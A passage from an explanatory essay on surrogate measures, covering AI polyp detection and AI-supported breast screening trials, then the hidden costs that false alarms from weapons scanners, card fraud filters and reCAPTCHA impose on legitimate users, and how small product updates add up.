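Sepsis can kill within days, so researchers could look for a fall in deaths soon after hospitals introduced TREWS and COMPOSER. Cancer usually takes years to develop, and most trials of AI for detecting it end long before researchers could measure an effect on deaths. These trials instead report a surrogate outcome, an intermediate result used in place of illness or death. For colonoscopy software, the surrogate is usually the number of polyps that doctors find. Software trained on the right label may still do little for patients if finding more polyps doesn't prevent more cancers.

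### From a polyp to a prevented death

Polyps are growths on the lining of the bowel. Some of them, called adenomas, can slowly turn into cancer. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes the polyps that appear on the screen. Removing one prevents a death only if all of these conditions hold:

- The polyp would have become cancer during the patient's lifetime.
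- The doctor removes all of it.
- A later examination would not have caught it in time.
- The cancer would have killed the patient.

Small polyps are less likely to meet these conditions than large ones. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026) defines an advanced adenoma as one that measures at least 10 mm or has certain abnormal features under the microscope. People with advanced adenomas have a much higher risk of later cancer than people with no polyps. Diminutive adenomas, which measure 5 mm or less, carry much less risk.

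Overdiagnosis means finding a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. It differs from a false alarm because the abnormality, such as an adenoma, exists and a laboratory will confirm it. Once a doctor has removed a polyp, nobody can observe whether it would have caused harm, so nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed. Researchers can only estimate how common overdiagnosis is by comparing large groups.

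Overdiagnosed patients still face the risks and burdens of treatment. Removing a polyp occasionally causes bleeding or tears the bowel. Many patients with adenomas also have to return for follow-up colonoscopies sooner than they otherwise would, and some worry about cancer in the meantime.

### Why doctors count adenomas

The adenoma detection rate is the share of a doctor's screening colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. According to MDedge's *Improved adenoma detection rate found protective against interval cancers, death*, a US task force proposed it as a quality measure in 2002 because colonoscopists seemed to vary greatly in how many adenomas they found and how well they prevented cancer.

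Counting later cancers would test a doctor's work more directly than detection rates do, but it takes too long. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, followed the patients of 136 gastroenterologists in California over 13 years and found 712 cancers that appeared between six months and ten years after a colonoscopy. That is about five per doctor, too few to tell a careless doctor from an unlucky one. A hospital can calculate detection rates as soon as the laboratory reports come back.

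The same study strongly supported the proxy. Doctors' detection rates ranged from 7% to 53%. Patients of doctors in the top fifth were 48% less likely to develop one of these later cancers than patients of doctors in the bottom fifth, and 62% less likely to develop a fatal one. Each additional percentage point in the detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer.

Colonoscopies miss about a quarter of adenomas. Some are hidden from the camera behind folds, but doctors also overlook adenomas that are on the screen. The World Endoscopy Organization's position statement, *Benefits and challenges in implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cites a study in which doctors failed to recognise 14% of adenomas even though the camera had shown them.

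Developers built computer-aided detection to catch the adenomas that doctors overlook during colonoscopy. As the doctor slowly withdraws the colonoscope, a model analyses the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Some systems also make a sound. The doctor then decides whether the polyp is real and whether to remove it. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) compares the software to a second observer, but the software can't find a polyp that the camera doesn't show.

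### Does raising the detection rate prevent cancer?

Corley and colleagues compared different doctors, and those who find many adenomas may also inspect for longer, spot flat growths that others miss and remove polyps more completely. If so, a high detection rate is partly a sign of a careful doctor, and software could raise the rate without making the doctor more careful, which would be an example of causal Goodhart. The rate also counts each patient only once, so a doctor who stops looking after the first adenoma scores as well as one who finds four.

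Doctors whose detection rates changed over time provide better evidence. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of a scalable training program on the quality of colonoscopy performance*, gave 86 doctors a 30-minute online course on finding adenomas. The doctors' detection rates immediately rose by about three percentage points, and each one-point rise was associated with a 4% lower risk of later cancer among their patients. This makes it more plausible that raising the rate saves lives. But the course taught doctors to search better, which could help them find dangerous polyps as well as tiny ones. Software that mostly detects more tiny polyps might not have the same effect.

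The benefit may also level off. Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues followed 485,615 patients of 789 doctors in Poland for *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk* (2024). The table shows later cancers per 100,000 patients per year.

| Doctor's starting detection rate | Rate did not improve | Rate improved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 26% | 40.7 | 31.8 |
| Above 26% | 22.5 | 23.4 |

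Among doctors whose adenoma detection rates started above 26%, improvement made no detectable difference to cancer rates, although a benefit of about six fewer cancers per 100,000 patients per year could have gone undetected. If the benefit stops near 26%, AI would prevent cancers mainly in patients whose doctors find few adenomas. In trials of the software, doctors working without it already averaged about 37%.

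### What the trials measured

*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) summarises 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 participants.

| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Patients with at least one advanced growth found | 11.5% | 12.7% |
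| Patients with at least one non-precancerous polyp found | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Adenomas missed, in trials that examined patients twice | 35% | 16% |

The software helps doctors find more adenomas, but most of the additional ones are very small. The share of patients with an advanced growth rose by about one percentage point. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy rose by 0.01, a change small enough to be due to chance. None of the trials measured whether the software reduced later cancers or deaths.

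Part of the gain may come from doctors looking harder when they know the software is on. Spadaccini and colleagues describe a study that avoided this problem by showing the software's output only to a second observer. In that study, the software added just 1.1 percentage points to the detection rate, and the extra detections changed the follow-up schedule of 2.3% of patients.

Studies of routine practice have also found smaller gains. In about 17,600 colonoscopies analysed in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026), doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients when they used AI and 27.3% when they did not. They found advanced adenomas in 5.6% of patients with AI and 5.7% without it. Patients were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups could have affected the results.

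*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the software at four Taiwanese hospitals whose doctors were already finding adenomas in more than half of the patients they screened. The analysis included 1,356 people, nearly two-thirds of whom had tested positive for blood in their stool.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
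|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 53.3% | 58.5% |
| Diminutive adenomas per patient | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Advanced adenomas per patient | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Patients who had a non-precancerous polyp removed | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Patients due back in three to five years under US guidelines | 7.2% | 10.4% |

The rise in the detection rate narrowly missed statistical significance. About three-quarters of the additional adenomas were diminutive, and the difference in advanced adenomas was well within what chance could produce. The detection rate rose most among less experienced doctors, from 47.9% to 58.0%. Unlike the pooled trials, this trial found no significant increase in needless removals.

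The extra follow-up depended on which guidelines doctors applied. Under European guidelines, the share of patients due back in three years was 18.4% with AI and 17.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Medical societies could therefore reduce the burden by changing their rules on small adenomas.

### Estimating cancers from adenomas

Researchers have used simulation because there is no trial data on cancers. *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2025) modelled 100,000 Europeans in their sixties for ten years after a screening colonoscopy. Bretthauer and colleagues report the same model's estimate of deaths.

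| Per 100,000 people over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needing follow-up colonoscopy | 26,453 | 32,819 | 6,366 more (about 5,800 to 6,900 more) |
| Colorectal cancers | 824 | 713 | 111 fewer (430 fewer to 210 more) |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 150 | 130 | 20 fewer (100 fewer to 180 more) |

For each cancer averted, about 57 more people would need follow-up. The model predicted no meaningful change in bleeding or bowel tears. The increase in follow-up is fairly certain, but the effect on cancers could range from a large benefit to a modest harm.

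The ratio is different for people who have a colonoscopy only after a positive stool test. For this group, the model estimated that AI would lead to 50 fewer cancers and 819 more people in follow-up per 100,000, or about 16 more people in follow-up for each cancer averted. More than half of the group would need follow-up even without AI, so AI adds less to the burden.

The estimate of cancers averted also depends on the proxy, because the model derived it from the observed link between doctors' adenoma detection rates and their patients' later cancers. The estimate therefore assumes that a rise in the detection rate due to AI protects patients as much as a rise due to skill. If the software mainly adds diminutive adenomas, the true benefit would be smaller. However, some adenomas may take more than ten years to become cancers, and the model would not count any benefit from removing those.

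Models of screening in the United States have given more optimistic results. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes one that projected 7,194 fewer cancers and 2,089 fewer deaths a year, on the assumption that the gains in detection would persist over repeated screenings and prevent cancer. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* summarises another, which estimated 79 fewer cancers per 10,000 people over a lifetime. If AI helped only doctors with detection rates below 25%, the estimate was still 67. This fits the Polish finding that patients benefit most when the doctors with the lowest rates improve.

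Researchers testing these predictions would need to follow roughly 100,000 people in each trial group for ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 824 to 713 cancers per 100,000. Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, hope that ACCEPT, a large study now under way, will help show whether better detection reduces cancers and deaths.

### Three panels and three recommendations

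In 2025, three expert panels drew on largely the same trials and gave different advice.

A panel convened by the medical journal *The BMJ* weakly recommended against routine use in its guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025). The panel judged the benefits small and uncertain, and the extra follow-up likely to affect many patients. Its members were three patient partners, 11 healthcare providers and seven specialists in research methods.

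The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software. It asked researchers to focus on outcomes such as later cancers instead of polyp counts, and said guidance on follow-up intervals should be reassessed as detection rises.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weakly recommended AI for screening and follow-up colonoscopies, by 13 votes to six. Its members chose between two prepared statements, which Bretthauer and colleagues reproduce. According to both, the benefits are uncertain and the software may lead to more follow-up, anxiety and overdiagnosis. The statements differ in whether they put more weight on the chance of avoiding cancer and death or on avoiding these burdens.

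The BMJ and European panels differ mainly in that value judgement. The BMJ panel also considered patients with symptoms, whom the European recommendation excludes, but this doesn't explain their disagreement about screening. The AGA made a different judgement, about whether such uncertain evidence can support any recommendation.

The BMJ and European panels each based their advice on a guess about what most well-informed patients would want. Bretthauer and colleagues report that the BMJ panel found no relevant studies of patients' preferences about this software. Researchers could ask patients directly. According to the European model, AI would raise a person's chance of needing follow-up within ten years from about 26% to 33%, and might lower their chance of colorectal cancer from 0.82% to 0.71%. Only some people would accept that exchange, so a single recommendation will not suit everyone.

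### Do doctors lose skill?

Doctors who rely on AI might become worse at finding polyps without it. This could happen with any detector people come to depend on, so it is separate from harm caused by optimising the wrong measure.

A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. One possible reason is that doctors search less of the screen when they expect the software to point things out. An eye-tracking study found that doctors' gaze travelled less when the software was on.

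Zhou points out that the patients differed before and after the change, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy also stayed at about 0.06. Doubt about whether finding extra small adenomas helps patients is an equally good reason to be cautious about treating this decline as harm.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three periods. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

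| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's performance after its removal differed significantly from before. But the study was too small to rule out a decline. For experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish decline. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period.

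Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so a loss of attention might fade once the software is gone. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors maintained their unassisted detection rates after AI arrived. But doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the software.

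### Breast screening in Sweden

A large trial of AI in breast screening counted cancers that appeared after screening as well as those found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on this Swedish trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

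The table combines these results with earlier detection figures from the same trial, which Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

| Outcome | Standard screening | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

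Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Their number is a surrogate for deaths, but a better one than the number of cancers found by screening. Finding a harmless cancer raises the detection count but can't reduce interval cancers, because a harmless cancer would never have caused symptoms.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% fewer to 18% more). AI-supported screening did meet the trial's preset standard of being no more than 20% worse on this measure.

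The statistically significant rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. If AI had found the same extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The remaining extra cancers may be ones that would have become apparent later, which would make early detection valuable, or ones that would never have become apparent, which would make them overdiagnosed. The next round of screening could help distinguish these possibilities, because if AI found cancers early, fewer should remain to be found among the same women. Sensitivity improved for invasive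 cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they started, which are more likely to be harmless. This suggests that overdiagnosis is not the main explanation, but Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

In the trial, AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, a benefit that doesn't depend on a surrogate for health. Colonoscopy software, by contrast, adds about half a minute to each examination. The Swedish system could therefore be worth using even if it saves no additional lives, as long as it doesn't cause more missed cancers or overdiagnosis.

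## Security systems and the costs they place on legitimate users

A woman who attends breast screening accepts the risk of a false alarm for a chance of earlier treatment. People wrongly flagged by a security system often get much less in return. When a bank declines a genuine purchase, for example, it avoids a small risk of fraud, but the customer has to find another way to pay.

Operators of weapons scanners, fraud filters and the tests that websites use to keep out bots count the threats they stop. Legitimate users lose time, lose a purchase or come under suspicion, and the operator often keeps no record of those losses. An operator that judges its system by threats stopped will tend to make it more sensitive than its users would want.

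### Where to set the alarm

The operator of a security system usually chooses its threshold, as a hospital does with a sepsis alarm. A lower threshold stops more threats but also more innocent people. In *False Positives in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Wallny assigns a cost to each possible result, which is enough to work out the best threshold.

Let *M* be the cost of missing a fraud, *H* the cost of handling a fraud that the system catches, and *F* the cost of declining a genuine purchase. Approving a genuine purchase costs nothing. If a purchase has a probability *p* of being fraudulent, approving it costs *p* × *M* on average, and declining it costs *p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *F*. Declining is cheaper when *p* is above this threshold:

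*p*\* = *F* / (*F* + *M* − *H*)

For a hypothetical $200 purchase, the bank loses $200 if it approves a fraud and spends $10 on staff time whenever it declines, rightly or wrongly. It minimizes its own losses by declining when the probability of fraud exceeds 10/200, or 5%. If a wrongly declined customer also loses $30 in time and inconvenience, the total cost of a wrongful decline, *F*, is $40, and the threshold that minimizes combined losses rises to 17%.

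The difference matters most for purchases between the two thresholds. If the bank declines 100 purchases that each have a 10% chance of being fraudulent, it stops ten frauds and saves $1,900. Declining the other 90 costs it $900, leaving it $1,000 ahead. The 90 legitimate customers lose $2,700 in total. The bank's fraud figures improve, but the bank and its customers together are $1,700 worse off.

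A fair calculation also has to include the trouble that stopping fraud spares customers. If each victim would have spent $40 worth of time getting the money back, *M* rises to $240 and the best threshold falls to 15%. In this example, counting everyone's costs still favours fewer alarms than counting only the bank's. The result would reverse if missed threats hurt users far more than false alarms do, as a missed gun in a school might.

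### Evolv and the missed knife

Evolv Technologies makes walk-through scanners for schools, stadiums and hospitals. The scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to assess the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed a complaint against the company. By then, more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

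According to the complaint, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone brought into a school in October 2022 and used to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that this was double the earlier rate. If the rate is the share of harmless people flagged, needless searches at a school of 1,000 pupils would rise from about 250 each morning to about 500.

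Customers can adjust the system's sensitivity, NBC Chicago reported, so the school had to choose between missing knives and searching half its pupils. The harm from a missed knife is more visible than the harm from unnecessary searches, because everyone in the district heard about the stabbing while nobody publishes how long pupils spend opening their bags.

#### Two separate problems

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's two charges against Evolv, which concerned its marketing rather than its choice of threshold. The first was that Evolv made false or unsupported claims about how well its scanner worked, including that people could walk through without stopping or emptying their pockets. The second was that Evolv presented a test report as fully independent although it had helped design the test and remove negative findings. Evolv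 settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The settlement bars it from misrepresenting the scanner's performance and lets some schools cancel their contracts.

Even with honest advertising, officials using the scanner would have had to weigh missed knives against needless searches. But the marketing made that choice harder to plan for, because a school that expects few false alarms will not budget for guards to deal with them. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives. It told customers that the setting would still miss some, would raise more false alarms and might require more staff.

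Evolv's interim chief executive, Mike Ellenbogen, told the BBC that the inquiry concerned "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness. The former superintendent in Utica, New York, where the stabbing took place, had earlier told the BBC that the scanner "truly, truly does not find knives". Utica cancelled its contract.

Many other schools kept their Evolv scanners. Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, interviewed school security directors who were pleased with the scanners, including one who said he had confiscated several guns on the first day. The publisher, Hunterbrook Media, disclosed that an affiliated fund held Evolv shares, so it had a financial interest in favorable coverage. Yet the article includes unflattering data that Dorchester County, Maryland, released in response to a freedom of information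 request.

#### What the scanners found

New York City tested Evolv scanners in its subway in the summer of 2024. The police released the results in a four-sentence statement, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The table compares those results with seven months of scans in Dorchester County. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | New York subway | Dorchester County |
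|---|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 | 145,460 |
| False alarms | 118 | 33,392 |
| Weapons found | 12 knives, no guns | 123, including guns and knives |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 4.3% | 23% |
| Alarms per weapon found | 11 | 272 |

If each false alarm in Dorchester County took 30 seconds to resolve, the alarms together took about 278 hours, or a little over two hours per weapon. Many parents would accept that delay to keep a gun out of a school, but probably not to find a penknife. New York police declined to say whether the 12 knives were illegal or were pocket knives that riders may carry.

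The subway's lower rate does not mean that its scanners were better. Under the policy in the NYPD's *Electromagnetic Weapons Detection System* (2024), officers searched riders' bags by hand while the scanner checked the riders themselves, whereas school scanners often have to screen laptops and ring binders. CBS News reported that Mayor Eric Adams predicted every turnstile would eventually detect guns. At the trial's rate of 4.3%, every million riders would set off about 43,000 false alarms.

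The statement left out most of the trial's burden on riders. The police did not disclose how long each screening took, how many officers it required or how many people refused. Riders could refuse screening, but they then could not enter the subway at that checkpoint.

#### Measuring deterrence

The police also wanted the checkpoints to deter attacks. If people leave their weapons at home because of the scanners, there will be fewer to find, so finding no guns is hard to interpret. The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers, said the subway results showed that the programme had failed. In Prince William County, Virginia, scanners also found no guns in their first school year, and the number of other weapons fell by 72%. A school board member there called this a good return on the investment.

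A small trial of weapons scanners may find no guns because guns are rare, because their owners stayed away, or because the scanners missed them. A count of weapons found can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is a poor proxy for safety. If the scanners deter people from bringing weapons, the count falls, and a security director judged on it would appear to be failing.

Counts of violent incidents are more informative. In Alexandria, Virginia, weapons-related incidents fell by 71% during a pilot of the scanners. Half of the nearly 1,900 survey respondents there thought the schools were safer, while 27% disagreed. Most (84%) disagreed that screening took too long. A Utah district that KSL contacted also called the scanners an "effective deterrent". But these are before-and-after comparisons, and districts often buy scanners after an unusually bad year, so incidents would probably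 have fallen anyway. A district could learn more by moving its scanners among randomly chosen schools and comparing violence with and without them, although serious attacks are so rare that even a large district might see no difference.

An ordinary metal detector may also be the right comparison. In a passage of its complaint quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the FTC called "weapons detection" a "marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal. The EFF put the scanners' cost at five times that of traditional metal detectors. In the Utah district, guards cost more than the machines, at $250,000 a year compared with $280,000 for a four-year lease.

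Recent cases support both sides. A Texas student faced charges in November 2026 after an Evolv scanner detected a gun at school, according to KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026). SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that Evolv gained 70 customers in the second quarter of that year. But TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that a school switched off another company's system because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Operators do sometimes do something about false alarms, at least when their own staff have to deal with them.

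#### When a false alarm brings the police

The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on who responds. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports on a lawsuit by four teenagers over an incident outside a Maryland high school in October 2025. Omnilert's system, which searches security camera footage for guns, had allegedly mistaken a bag of Doritos for one. The teenagers say police arrived with guns drawn, ordered them onto their knees, and handcuffed and searched them.

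Omnilert's own staff review alerts before passing them to the school, and someone had already cancelled this one. If the allegations are true, inaccurate software and poor communication caused the harm, and a different threshold might not have prevented it. The case is still relevant to choosing a threshold, because *F* is an average over all false alarms. If a few false alarms end with police officers pointing guns at children, an operator that counts only the usual half-minute search will underestimate *F*.

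### Declining genuine purchases

Banks have more reason than subway operators to care about false alarms, because an annoyed customer can switch to another card. In a survey that Wallny cites, 32% of customers said they had abandoned a card after it was wrongly declined, and another 26% had used it less.

Ordinary accuracy scores do not show these losses. Wallny used a public dataset of 590,540 card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. On this data, a system that approved every purchase would be 96.5% accurate but stop no fraud. Accuracy also weights all errors equally, so declining someone's grocery purchase counts the same as approving a $5,000 theft.

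Wallny therefore also compared models by how much money they would save a card issuer compared with no fraud detection. The table shows four of these models and a combination that declines a purchase when at least two of three models would. The standard score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how high positive predictive value stays as sensitivity rises. A perfect score is 1.

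| Model | Standard score | Frauds caught | Genuine purchases declined per fraud caught | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.665 | 79% | 2.6 | $271,464 |
| Neural network | 0.624 | 76% | 2.2 | $325,112 |
| XGBoost | 0.618 | 58% | 0.7 | $278,868 |
| Random forest | 0.556 | 39% | 0.3 | $173,007 |
| Combination | 0.663 | 74% | 1.1 | $377,041 |

CatBoost had the highest standard score and caught the most frauds, but the neural network saved about $54,000 more. It declined fewer genuine purchases and was apparently better at catching large frauds. The combination saved the most, mainly by cutting false alarms.

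Wallny counts the issuer's costs, however, and not the customer's. The table implies that the neural network would wrongly decline about four times as many purchases as XGBoost. By a rough calculation, XGBoost would become the better of the two if each wrongly declined purchase caused the customer about $10 worth of trouble, though the combination would still beat both.

#### What a false decline costs

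Wallny assumes that half of wrongly declined purchases go through on a second attempt. In the other half, the issuer spends €10 handling the customer, and 32% of those customers drop the card. European Central Bank data from 2018 put average spending at €3,115 per card per year. The issuer earns a fee of 1.75%, so each lost customer costs it about €55 in the first year. The average cost per false decline is therefore about €13.70. The paper gives €15.63, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but correcting it would not change which model saves the most.

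Researchers at MIT and the Spanish bank BBVA arrived at a much lower value. MIT News' *Reducing false positives in credit card fraud detection* reports that their model cut false alarms from 289,000 to 133,000 on a set of 1.8 million transactions. They estimated that this and catching more fraud would have saved the bank €190,000, which is about €1.20 per false alarm avoided. According to Wallny, the researchers counted the fee lost on the declined purchase but not staff time or lost customers.

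Both values are far smaller than an often-repeated estimate of $118 billion from a 2015 report by Javelin Strategy & Research, a consultancy. Wallny describes the figure as the value of US sales wrongly declined in 2014, about 3% of the retail market, when card fraud cost $9 billion. MIT News describes it as revenue that wrongful declines can cost a bank.

The two descriptions imply very different losses. At a fee of 1.75%, card issuers would have earned only about $2 billion on $118 billion of sales. Shops could have lost much more, but many shoppers presumably paid with another card or in cash, or bought the same thing elsewhere. Comparing the $118 billion with the $9 billion lost to fraud also doesn't show that the filters did more harm than good, because that depends on how much fraud would have occurred without them. The estimate is also 12 years old. The European calculations are a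 better guide to what one false decline costs a bank, but they don't give a total for the economy.

### The time people spend on reCAPTCHA

Many websites ask visitors to prove that they are human by ticking a box or picking out pictures of objects such as traffic lights. Google's reCAPTCHA is the most common of these tests. For *Dazed & Confused* (2023), Searles, Prapty and Tsudik added reCAPTCHA to a real account system at the University of California, Irvine, and recorded more than 3,600 people using it over 13 months. Ticking the box took 1.85 seconds on average, and the picture test took 10.4 seconds. Most people saw only the box, so the overall average was 3.53 seconds.

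The paper estimates how much time people worldwide have spent on reCAPTCHA. More than half of that time went to the first version, in which people typed distorted words.

| | Sessions | Seconds per session | Hours | Value at $7.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (five years) | 183 billion | 9.8 | 497 million | $3.7 billion |
| Version 2 (nine years) | 329 billion | 3.53 | 322 million | $2.4 billion |
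| Total | 512 billion | 5.8 | 819 million | $6.1 billion |

The paper's introduction attributes all 512 billion sessions to version 2, but the paper's calculations show that the total covers both versions. The average loss per session is a little under six seconds, worth about 1.2 cents.

The weakest input is the number of sessions. Searles and colleagues took a figure of 100 million a day from a 2010 web page and assumed it stayed the same for 14 years. They consider this conservative because web use has grown. They asked Google for data, but its lawyers refused. If the true rate averaged 200 million a day, the total would double.

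The solving times may also be too low, because they come from students, who are fast. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, tested 1,400 people recruited online. Participants took 3 to 5 seconds for the checkbox and 14 to 26 seconds for the picture challenges, and older people were slower. Applying those times to version 2, with the same mix of checkboxes and pictures, would raise the total from 819 million hours to between 1.0 and 1.3 billion.

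The $7.50 hourly wage is a convention. Using the US federal minimum of $7.25 would lower the total to $5.9 billion. Many users live in countries with lower wages, and many others earn several times as much. The calculation also assumes that six seconds are worth one six-hundredth of an hour's pay to the person who loses them.

None of these figures includes people who give up, and someone who gives up on opening an account loses more than six seconds. In the study of 1,400 people, between 18% and 45% of participants quit after seeing the first test, depending on the task and the pay. People who want to buy a ticket or open an account are probably more persistent than paid volunteers, so the rate on real websites could be much lower.

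#### Is it worth six seconds?

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik conclude that reCAPTCHA offers "no real security" and that websites should stop using it. They cite research in which software passed the tests about as reliably as people do. If bots pass as easily as humans, the number of completed tests is now a poor proxy for how well a website is protected.

However, the paper did not measure how many bots reCAPTCHA stops on working websites. A test that a skilled attacker can beat may still stop cheaper bots or make large attacks too expensive. The study of 1,400 people lists what unchecked bots do, including posting fake reviews and buying up scarce goods, and users bear much of that harm. At 1.2 cents per session, the test would cover its cost if it prevented one $12 loss for every 1,000 sessions. That seems plausible for a site that sells concert tickets but unlikely for a form that isn't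 worth targeting with bots. Website owners could check by removing the test for a random share of visitors and comparing abuse in the two groups.

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik also argue that reCAPTCHA's true purpose is to collect tracking data and free image labels. If so, users would be losing time because they are exploited, not because a measure was badly chosen. They estimate that the tracking cookies are worth $888 billion. That figure is not credible, because they multiply a cookie's lifetime value by the number of sessions, and one cookie can last for many sessions. It is also nearly twice the $491 billion they give for worldwide digital advertising spending in 2021. Google may well profit from the data, but this calculation doesn't show that profit is the reason for the test.

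### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar calculation for security advice in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argued that people are often rational to ignore advice about passwords and suspicious links, though experts often call them lazy for it, because following the advice would take more of their time than the attacks do.

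Herley gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users each year and takes up ten hours of each victim's time. The average loss is 360 seconds per user per year, so even advice that prevented every attack would have to take less than one second a day to save time overall. Advice that takes a minute a day would take up about 60 times as much of users' time as the attack. Herley concluded that much security advice would do more harm than the attacks it addresses if people followed it.

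A security team can take up a lot of users' time without noticing. The team sees the victims of attacks but doesn't lose the time users spend on precautions, so every extra precaution looks worthwhile. Hospital staff who stop responding to frequent false alerts face a choice about their time similar to the one users face, but a case they miss can be fatal to the patient.

Averages can also understate the value of precautions. Losing ten hours at once, along with some savings, may hurt a victim more than losing a few seconds a day hurts everyone else, which is why people buy insurance. One person's precautions can also protect others, since criminals use hijacked accounts to attack the owner's friends. And the 1% attack rate in Herley's example depends on the precautions people already take. If a bank switched off its fraud filter because fraud was rare, fraud would soon become more common.

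## How divergence can grow through product updates and repeated use

Companies that run feeds and chatbots change them in small steps and judge each step separately, much as security teams add one precaution after another. After a year, a product can be very different even though nobody decided on the overall change.

### How an update reaches users

A team that wants to change a feed usually tests the new version against the old one on randomly chosen users, often for a week or two. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. According to the paper, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year. The companies care mostly about results over a quarter or a year, but they can't wait that long for every test.

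In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg describes how Spotify uses tests to decide on product updates. Each test has success metrics, which the team hopes to raise, and guardrail metrics, which must stay within acceptable limits. Spotify's long-term goal is retention, meaning that users keep coming back. Because retention takes months to measure, a team might use the number of songs people "like" as a proxy, but it could raise that number without improving retention just by making the like button bigger. Schultzberg has seen teams raise a proxy by 20% and find out later that the long-term metric had barely moved.

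Guardrails catch only the losses that someone measures and that the test is large enough to detect. Suppose a company tolerates a fall of up to 0.5% in a side metric per update. Twenty updates that each lower it by 0.1% would all pass, but together they would lower it by about 2%.

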